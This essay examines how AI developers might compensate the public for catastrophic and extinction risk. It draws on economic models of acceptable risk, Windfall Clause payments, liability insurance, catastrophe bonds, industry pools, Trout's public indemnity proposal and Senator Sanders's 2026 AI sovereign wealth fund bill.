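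With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is 4 per cent. In both cases, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption. If the danger is 2 per cent a year instead, that limit falls to five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so society should not run the AI at all under either assumption about utility.

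In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, and consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. If successful AI immediately made consumption infinite, a society with a relative risk aversion of 2 should accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1 per cent. This is half the one-in-seven limit, because people who would have grown richer anyway gain less from AI and lose more if it causes extinction.

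In the models, everyone has the same consumption, so everyone shares in the growth. If shareholders took most of that growth, a typical household would face the same danger for a smaller gain, so less risk would be worth taking for its sake. This is a good argument for sharing windfalls, although Jones asks when society should use AI, not what its developers owe.

### Longer lives instead of more money

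The acceptable risk of extinction is higher if AI also makes people live longer. Jones considers a case where successful AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 per cent growth and a relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. He explains that gains in lifespan are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Under the second formula, 40 years of life can't be worth more than 280 units, however rich a person becomes, but 80 years at her present consumption are worth 480.

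A developer whose AI cured cancer and heart disease might therefore offset a much larger risk than one whose AI only made people richer. But a cure helps only the people who receive it. A windfall share could help people pay for treatment, or a scheme could promise the treatment itself. For the girl in Azerbaijan, a right to the medicine might be worth much more than the cash.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from lifespan much further. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. Building it immediately would raise their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once. This holds when *x* is below about 97 per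 cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

The 97 per cent figure is a result about average lifespan, not a measure of how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom's fuller models include safety research that reduces the danger while people wait. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He also considers people who care less about years in the distant future. Discounting future years by 3 per cent annually lowers the threshold in the simple model from 97 to about 44 per cent.

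Bostrom's adjustment for people who value each additional year of life less than the one before also seems too small. He observes that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Yet with the value he chooses for this adjustment, a person who did not discount the future would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining lifespan, which is only slightly better odds than the coin flip.

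People with different amounts of life left would also accept different risks. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with five years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of death below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. So even if longer lives compensated the old for the risk, a developer might still owe the young more.

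In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race could kill him before he is 65. Another critic complained online that the paper's calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that the paper examines one moral viewpoint, which need not be correct but could form part of a better view.

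Studying one viewpoint at a time is reasonable, but this one leaves out concerns that matter for compensation. A mother might gladly risk her own life for a cure but demand far more to accept a risk to her child. The comparison with surgery also has a weakness. A heart patient chooses her operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone, including people who had refused to take the risk.

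### The risk of death that the Windfall Clause would cover

Governments often use the value of a statistical life to price small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

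Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. At $10 million, a 1 per cent risk of death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per head of about $85,000. The two utility formulas give a similar answer. They require consumption to rise by about 6 per cent, or roughly $2,500 a year for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, which adds up to $100,000 over 40 years.

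The Clause's worked example pays each person $49 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, one payment compensates for a risk of death of about one in 200,000, provided the recipient is certain to get the money if she survives. Forty annual payments compensate for a risk of about one in 5,000, or about one in 500,000 if the windfall has only a 1 per cent chance of arriving. The $49 is in 2010 dollars, and adjusting for inflation would raise these risks by about half. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even the much larger windfall that paid $1,800 a year would compensate for only about a 0.7 per cent risk after 40 years, if it was certain to arrive.

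The same payment covers a larger risk for poorer people. The $10 million figure is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption, which Jones puts at $56,000 for 2023. If a woman who lives on $1,000 a year also values her life at 180 times her annual consumption, a single $49 payment covers a risk of death of about one in 3,700. Broome explains that people in poor countries would pay less to avoid a risk because money is more valuable to them, not because their lives are worth less.

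No payment can reach people after extinction, so spending the money on making extinction less likely might benefit them more. Jones considers a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and supposes that enough spending could in principle halve it. On his central assumptions, the best choice would be to spend 15.8 per cent of national output on reducing the risk throughout that decade, even if nobody cared about future generations. The best amount can fall to zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. A windfall share could not fund the safety work needed before a dangerous system is first used, because the money would arrive only after AI had succeeded.

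## Insurance-like payments that fall due when harm occurs

Money can still help people who survive a disaster. For the woman with 100 to lose, paying her after the loss costs less than half as much as offering her an equally good windfall share. That comparison assumes that somebody would still have the money and would pay it. To check this, a designer needs to know who holds the money, whether it would survive the disaster, what triggers payment and what limits the cover has.

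| Arrangement | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | Where the cover stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages from the developer | The developer | A court ruling or a settlement | At what its assets fetch in bankruptcy |
| Liability insurance | An insurer | A court ruling or a settlement | At the policy limit and the list of exclusions |
| Outside reserve | A trustee | Harm that fits the terms of the trust | At the balance of the fund |
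| Catastrophe bond | A trustee, using investors' money | A disaster that fits the bond's definition | At the sum investors put in |
| Mutual pool | Other AI developers | A member's failure to pay its victims | At what the surviving members owe and can afford |
| State cover | Taxpayers | A law, or a vote after the disaster | At the legal cap, and often at the border |

### The judgment-proof problem

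Liability law already entitles people to damages when a developer wrongfully injures them, but the developer can be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay what it owes. A developer with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can cover at most 10% of its victims' losses. It also has less reason to prevent a disaster that large, because it won't have to pay the other $90 billion.

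*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tests whether AI companies could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most liability cover any company can buy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI might be able to raise the money, unless the bill frightened its investors away. Some of these figures are already out of date. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but by late 2026 it was taking in about $17 billion a quarter.

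But a disaster that caused $20 billion in losses would be a small one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) puts the direct health losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Many experts warn that AI could help terrorists cause an epidemic, and no company could pay for losses on that scale.

A developer's wealth may also shrink just when the people it has harmed need compensation. Much of that wealth is software, reputation and the skills of its staff, who can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Its stock market value depends on profits that the disaster may have made impossible. A developer that could easily pay $20 billion today might be unable to pay it the week after its AI shut down a country's hospitals.

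### Why insurers avoid AI disasters

Insurance works best when losses happen at different times. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance every year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth $100 million, and will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. It can charge each business a little over $100,000 a year and make a steady profit.

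Now suppose all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, so that either all of them fail or none does. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in one year in a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. That could happen in the first year, before the insurer has collected much in premiums. Insurers call this accumulation risk. This risk is high for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

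Insurers also lack a useful record of losses. They usually enter a new market with small policies and raise the limits as claims come in. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for AI agents because the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to the risks of current systems. In a catastrophe, the first claim could also bankrupt an insurer before it can learn from the loss.

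Insurers have coped with some risks of this kind. Trout reviews their record on nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks, and finds that they price risks fairly well when they have thought about them, even with rough estimates. They did badly with risks they had overlooked, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures of businesses during Covid-19. This is mildly encouraging, since insurers already know that an AI disaster is possible.

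The size of the losses is a harder problem. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, including hurricanes and car crashes. Trout and colleagues treat disasters that cost more than about $50 billion as almost uninsurable in ordinary private markets.

### Exclusions, new cover and new laws

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and courts usually interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. In 2025, Trout reported that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI mishaps seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots.

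Insurers have since begun to remove this cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusion clauses from ISO, which supplies policy wording to American insurers. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work.

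Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August and that insurers in the ordinary state-regulated market offered no replacement cover. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

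These clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they can also limit what victims recover. Suppose a builder's AI system miscalculates a load and a balcony falls on someone. Before the exclusion, she could have expected the builder's insurer to pay. Now she can collect only from the builder's own assets, so the judgment-proof problem arises with small firms as well as with AI developers.

Insurance policies offered little cover for catastrophes to begin with. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for any single error, however many people it hurts.

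Some insurers have started to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, though the terms are inconsistent. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, think that a business could buy billions of dollars of such cover by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. The cover would pay for everyday failures of AI agents, such as leaked customer data, deleted code and bad financial advice. But they also advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses that spread from a failure at a model supplier, and to make sure their policies don't unintentionally cover AI catastrophes. So even people who want much more AI insurance expect that ordinary policies would not pay for an AI disaster that people survived.

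New laws have not filled the gap. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*), not on whether a developer could pay for a disaster. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety, which Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) expects to cause conflict over who pays. Easier lawsuits would help people injured by a solvent company, but they would do little for the victims of a bankrupt one unless the law also required it to carry insurance or set money aside.

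### Compulsory insurance

Farquhar and colleagues described how such a requirement might work in biology. Their main example is research that makes flu viruses spread more easily, which could help scientists prepare for a pandemic but could also start one. A study for the American government put numbers on the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest pricing the risk alone and adding that price to the cost of the research. Scientists would still judge whether a project was worth funding, but would take into account its full cost to society.

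One way to set the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance. Many universities self-insure, and a pandemic would cost far more than they own. An outside insurer has more money and a reason to estimate the danger accurately. Farquhar and colleagues would also make laboratories liable for accidents even without proof of negligence, because after the Pirbright outbreak nobody could show who was at fault. The law would have to specify which losses count. Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might include damage to health but exclude lost tourism, for example.

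A similar law could require AI developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous system. An insurer would then hold the money, so it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that no working market for such insurance exists even for laboratories. The potential losses are too large, and the models needed to price them could cost more than insurers would earn from so few customers. Farquhar and colleagues propose subsidising the models and capping the laboratories' liability. A cap might persuade insurers to take part, but the insurer would pay victims of the worst accidents nothing above that amount.

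Trout proposes a narrower rule for AI, under which only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers could not exclude biological attacks or infrastructure failures. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Cover much above $500 million might not be available. Lawmakers would then have to encourage developers to insure one another or force insurers to share the risk through a joint association. Even at 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

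A policy's terms matter as much as the amount it covers. Insurers sometimes refuse claims when a customer has broken the terms, for example through gross negligence. If an AI developer's insurer could do this, victims might get no payout because the developer had been especially reckless. A compulsory scheme could avoid this by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the developer.

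Victims must also show that the developer is legally responsible. Trout and colleagues explain that investigators may need to examine records of an AI agent's instructions and actions, and rerun its prompts, to tell whether a failure came from the underlying model or from the company that adapted it. That may be impossible when harm is spread across millions of people and has many possible causes. Deaths and property damage made up only $56 billion of the estimated $150 billion in losses from the September 2001 attacks. Much of the rest came from frightened people changing how they spent their money. Courts would be unlikely to award damages for most losses of that kind, so liability insurance would not pay for them.

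### Money set aside before the disaster

A developer could instead put money in a trust that its creditors cannot touch. The trust's rules could let victims claim directly when a specified harm occurred, without waiting for a court to find the developer at fault. The money would survive the developer's bankruptcy if the trustee had invested it safely. A trust holding the developer's own shares would be nearly useless, because a disaster that ruined the developer would also wipe out the value of its shares, as it would the OpenAI Foundation's stake if the developer were OpenAI.

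The drawback is that the developer must set aside the whole sum at the start. An insurer can promise $1 billion each to many customers while holding much less than the total, because it doesn't expect them all to claim at once. A reserve of $1 billion covers only $1 billion of harm. If the developer could earn 10 per cent a year by investing in its business and the trust earns 4 per cent, the reserve costs the developer $60 million a year even if nothing goes wrong.

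Catastrophe bonds fund a reserve with investors' money. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive interest well above the normal rate. If no disaster that fits the bond's definition happens before the bond expires, they get their money back. If one does, they lose some or all of it, and the money they lose pays claims. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer way to finance cover for large accidents, because the money is already in place. Investors worldwide also have far more money to lend than insurers do.

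*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that no one has issued a catastrophe bond for AI because nobody has agreed on a good trigger. A hurricane bond can pay out based on measured wind speed. An AI bond might pay out when a model supplier has an outage or withdraws a model, but either event could cause little harm, and victims of a disaster that involved neither might get nothing. A bond also usually pays the insurer that issued it, so victims benefit only if they have a claim on that insurer. To compensate the public directly, the bond would have to name a victims' fund as the recipient.

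Investors may also suspect that AI companies know more about the danger than investors do. Trout and colleagues note that someone would still have to assess the risk before selling a bond, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that large AI incidents may prompt a market to develop. That market would come too late to compensate the victims of those incidents.

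### Making successful developers pay for failed ones

A mutual pool would use successful developers' money to pay a failed developer's victims. Trout and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the AI companies own a non-profit insurer that covers them all, as American nuclear operators do with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. In the other, the law makes the rest of the industry responsible for whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay.

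American nuclear law already uses a pool to compensate the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry as a whole covers the next $13 billion or so, and the government backs both. Farquhar and colleagues point out that companies don't have to set aside money for the industry's share. They promise to pay after an accident, so the money will be available only if they are still solvent.

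This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. After an accident at one company's nuclear plant, other electricity companies keep selling power because people still need it. An AI disaster could lead governments to ban the most advanced systems, as Bova and colleagues thought possible, and then every member of the pool could lose its income at once. There are also only a few large AI developers to share the bill. A pool would work best after a disaster that ruined one developer and left the others free to make money. Members could also contribute windfall shares, so that part of a later windfall would go to people hurt by a rival's AI.

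Contributions collected in advance would be more secure. A mutual insurer that collected $1 billion a year and invested it safely would have about $10 billion after ten years, plus interest, whatever had happened to its members. But it would have only $1 billion in the first year, so it would still need promises or outside cover for an early disaster.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments end up paying for large disasters whether or not they have agreed to. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can't credibly say it will refuse relief to victims, so it already insures AI disasters without charging for it. An explicit promise would tell people what to expect and let the government demand premiums or safety measures in return. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism and building projects stalled, and a federal guarantee helped bring private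 insurers back.

A government can raise more money than any insurer by taxing and borrowing, and it can pay people without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. But it usually covers only people within its borders, so a girl in Azerbaijan could not expect much from the American government, and her own government has far less money. A scheme that claims to compensate everyone at risk would need a treaty, or a fund that foreigners could claim from.

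Farquhar and colleagues propose a version in which the state charges for the risk in advance. A public body would estimate the expected harm from a type of research, convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, and make laboratories pay that amount before they began. This charge is better suited than liability insurance to deliberate misuse because it applies even when nobody could later prove who was responsible, for instance if terrorists used a published method.

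Even a correct charge doesn't guarantee enough money for victims. If a project has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the correct charge is $100 million. If the accident happened, that payment would cover 0.01 per cent of the loss, and the rest would have to come from other projects' payments or from taxpayers.

### Trout's public indemnity

Trout (2024) makes the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. It starts from a law that makes only developers liable for AI disasters too large to insure. Anyone who trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government programme that would pay the damages they owed.

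The government would ask experts every year or so how likely various disasters were. Experts would typically estimate the chance of a particular disaster within a certain time, given the computing power used to train an AI system. An agency would separately estimate how bad each disaster would be. Both estimates would determine the fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for improvements in efficiency. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey.

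The people who know most about the danger work for the developers, who want low fees. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for honest answers to questions whose correct answers nobody can check. This makes it attractive for rating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a reward for a correct prediction.

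Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the experts are asked whether the chance of a disaster is above 5 per cent. They all predict that 25 per cent of them will say yes, but 40 per cent do. "Yes" then scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47, and "no" scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22, so experts who said yes earn more. Experts also earn a separate reward for predicting the others' answers accurately, so they have no reason to distort their predictions.

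Experts have an incentive to answer honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the danger is high will expect more colleagues to share that view than an expert who believes it is low would. She should therefore expect her true opinion to be more common than the group predicts, and so to earn a good score. This reasoning holds only if she thinks most of the others will be honest too.

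Developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate could save them far more in fees than they would earn from the survey. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, fining companies that collude, and surveying far more independent experts than developers. These measures should help, but the method rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. If most experts share a mistaken belief about AI, the fees will be wrong too, and there is no record of past losses to use to correct them.

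Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, one adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing.

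Whether victims receive anything depends on the disaster. If it were survivable, the government would owe them damages because it had taken over the developer's liability. The fees would cover little of this, so taxpayers would have to pay the rest. At $100 million a run, 20 runs would raise $2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, and the government might already have spent that money on research.

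Nobody would be paid after extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against that risk, meaning they could not pay the damages. For extinction, then, the fee is not really insurance. Trout also describes the scheme as a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes someone bear the cost their activity imposes on others. It may be a good tax, but the only compensation it would give the people at risk is whatever safety the research provided.

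### A disaster larger than the cover

Suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of damage to homes, businesses and health, not counting lives lost. The developer goes bankrupt, and its remaining assets raise $4 billion for victims. It has $500 million of liability insurance and a $1 billion catastrophe bond, and the other developers have promised up to $13 billion through a pool. The government has agreed to add up to $40 billion. The insurance and pool are about as large as the nuclear industry's, and the other figures are invented.

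In the first column below, the rest of the AI industry is unharmed. In the second, governments ban advanced AI after the disaster, so the developer's assets sell for only $1 billion and its rivals can pay only a quarter of what they promised.

| Source of money | Share of the loss it pays if other AI companies are unharmed | Share of the loss it pays if the AI industry collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's remaining assets | 4% | 1% |
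| Liability insurance | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe bond | 1% | 1% |
| Industry pool | 13% | 3.25% |
| Government | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody (victims bear it) | 41.5% | 54.25% |

If everyone recovers the same proportion of their losses, a person who lost $50,000 gets back $29,250 in the first case and $22,875 in the second. Without the government's money, she would get $9,250 or $2,875.

The cover would meet very little of the loss in a disaster as costly as Covid-19. If losses came to $10 trillion and the same arrangements paid in full, victims would recover less than 0.6 per cent, and the person who lost $50,000 would get about $290.

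Partial cover can still be very valuable when it pays a good part of the loss. If the woman with 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 recovers 58.5 per cent of her loss, as in the first column, she ends up with about 67 instead of 20. With logarithmic utility, that removes three-quarters of the harm to her, because the first dollars she gets back are the ones she needs most. The windfall share needed to compensate her for the risk falls from 19.6 to about 4.6 if she is certain to receive it when spared, and from 71 to about 14 if the windfall has only a 30 per cent chance. A developer that can't insure people fully could therefore bring its windfall promise much closer to adequate compensation by insuring them in part.

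### Insurance needs someone who can still pay

Insurance can compensate people for a loss only if someone still has the money to pay after the loss occurs. Suppose ten people with 100 each agree to cover one another's losses. If one of them loses 80, the other nine can cover it by paying about 9 each. If five of them lose 80 each, the group has 600 left, which is 60 each if they share it equally, and no contract can restore everyone to 100. If all ten lose 80, the agreement is worthless even if nobody breaks it, because each person has only 20 left.

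A disaster could weaken insurers without striking everybody directly, because insurers invest their premiums. Trout and colleagues point out that a crash in AI shares would hurt even an insurer that had never covered AI. Companies connected with AI account for about three-quarters of the return on large American shares since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A reserve should therefore hold assets that would keep their value if the AI industry collapsed, and an insurer should show that it could still pay claims after such a collapse.

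Governments can create money after a disaster, but they can't create the food or medicine people want to buy with it. If an AI-designed disease has closed farms and factories across the world, larger payments will mostly raise prices. Stocks of grain, vaccines and spare parts for power stations could then be more useful to the survivors than a fund of the same value.

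## Payments made before the outcome is known

An upfront payment reaches people while the AI companies are still in business, so it does not depend on anyone having money after a disaster. If a developer gives the girl in Azerbaijan $1,000 in 2027 and goes bankrupt in 2035, she keeps the $1,000. If its AI kills her in 2035, she will at least have had eight years to spend it. In that case, insurance could help only her heirs, and a windfall share would probably never be owed.

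But an upfront payment gives the people harmed most no more than anyone else. Someone who loses her home and her health in a disaster has received the same $1,000 as someone who loses nothing. Endörfer's 50 cents for Jeb, also an upfront payment, seemed callous for this reason.

### Cash and fees

The simplest advance payment is cash to each person. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, a developer that raised everyone's chance of dying by one in 100,000 would owe each person $100, or $800 billion for eight billion people. Scaling the payments to local incomes might reduce the total to a little over $100 billion. Even that is more than twice the annual revenue of OpenAI, which spends more than it earns. A full year of that revenue, split equally, would give each person about $6.

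A government could instead collect from the whole industry by charging a fee on large training runs or on computing power. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, cites a projection that worldwide AI investment will exceed $1 trillion in 2026 (*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). A 10 per cent levy on that investment would raise about $100 billion, or $12.50 for each person on Earth. At the American value of a life, this would compensate each person for a one in 800,000 risk of death.

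A fee has an advantage over a windfall share because it falls due when a developer does the dangerous work, so even a company that later goes bankrupt will have paid. However, computing power is a crude measure of danger. One training run could produce a model that designs drugs, while another of the same size could produce one that breaks into power stations. This is why Farquhar et al. and Trout wanted fees based on risk. A fee also compensates nobody until the government passes the money on to the people at risk.

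### Spending on protection

Money can also reduce the danger. It can pay for measures that make a disaster less likely, such as testing models before release or stopping thieves from copying them, and for measures that limit the losses, such as vaccine factories and backup power for hospitals.

The woman with 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 needed 13.1 in cash beforehand. If protection halved the chance of disaster, she would need only 7.1. If it halved the loss instead, she would need 4.9. Both kinds of protection reduce her average loss by the same amount, but halving the loss is worth more to her because it keeps her out of the worst poverty. A developer that could halve her loss for less than 8.2 would therefore do better to spend the money on protection than to give it to her.

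It is less clear that protection counts as compensation. A builder who digs a trench across a footpath has to fence it off, but the fence is part of the care he owes the people who walk there, not compensation. Safety testing seems to be the same. A developer that cuts the risk it creates from 10 per cent to 5 per cent still creates a 5 per cent risk. By Nozick's definition, it owes less than before but has not yet compensated anyone, even if it takes more care than the law requires.

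Protection against other dangers can be compensation, though. Suppose a developer adds one in 1,000 to everyone's chance of dying from an engineered disease, then pays for vaccines and air filters that take one in 1,000 off everyone's chance of dying from natural ones. People's prospects are then as good as before. This is arguably better compensation for a risk of death than money, just as longer lives were better compensation than money in Jones's model. The filters would probably stop some engineered diseases too, but that part of the benefit only reduces the compensation owed.

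A company could present its ordinary safety work as a gift to the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anyone auditing a compensation scheme should exclude money the developer would have spent anyway.

Protection can reach people who would not receive cash. An AI system that is less likely to kill everyone protects the girl in Azerbaijan without anyone having to find her or send her money, but a stockpile of medicine in Ohio does not protect her.

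### The Sanders bill

A company without spare cash can still pay in shares. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies hand half their equity to a public fund. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or the most powerful AI models. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days.

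The companies would pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The fund's stake would stay at 50 per cent afterwards. If a company sold $1 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund the same number, so in effect half of the new money would belong to the public.

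In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. A payout of 5 per cent a year would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States. These payments would be much larger than the $49 in the Windfall Clause's example and would come much sooner, since the $49 would arrive in 2060, if at all.

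The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, either on direct payments or on things like health care, education and housing, so it does not guarantee anyone $1,000. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, though he conceded that many AI firms are not profitable. Private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. A company that is losing money can pay dividends only by borrowing, selling assets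 or spending its investors' cash.

The findings in Sanders's bill base the public's claim to the fund on the books, songs, code and conversations that companies used to train their models. Sanders does not present the fund as compensation for risk. It is closer to a fair return, but the public is owed it for supplying the material rather than for bearing the danger.

The votes that come with the shares may matter more than the dividend to someone worried about a disaster. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Shareholders could not sue those representatives for putting public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders wants to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". With half the votes, the commission could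 block most decisions that need a majority. The bill therefore offers a kind of protection as well as money, though how well it protected people would depend on whom the president chose.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, objects that the government would use its board seats for political ends. It also fears that having representatives with the same goals on every board would weaken competition, although the bill forbids the commission from coordinating rival companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with so much money in AI would have reasons to keep the companies from failing. The bill bans the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

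Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, unless someone reintroduces it.

### Other proposals from 2026

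OpenAI has suggested a much smaller public stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was privately pitching government ownership before Sanders announced his plan, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). In the version Quartz (2026) describes, OpenAI and rivals such as Google, Meta and Anthropic would each give 5 per cent of their shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. Even if this covered every company in Sanders's bill, a 5 per cent annual payout would give each American only about $100. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary in July and pointed out that the government would gain a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

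President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public" but did not say how large they would be. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly favours a wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would rather put shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for American children. The White House had published no details by July. The Financial Express reports that two law professors have proposed a tax payable in shares that would not give the government control. This would avoid some of the objections to Sanders's board seats but also give up the protection those seats might bring.

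The Trump Accounts opened on 4 July and are already attracting private gifts. *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the investor Brad Gerstner expects private commitments of more than $100 billion within a year. That would be about $1,400 for each of the country's 72 million children. In October Elon Musk promised every child one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (Brady, 2026) values the gift at about $10.7 billion, or $148 a child. Musk has given few details of how it will work. *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) notes that giving shares away would save him about $2.5 billion in capital gains tax.

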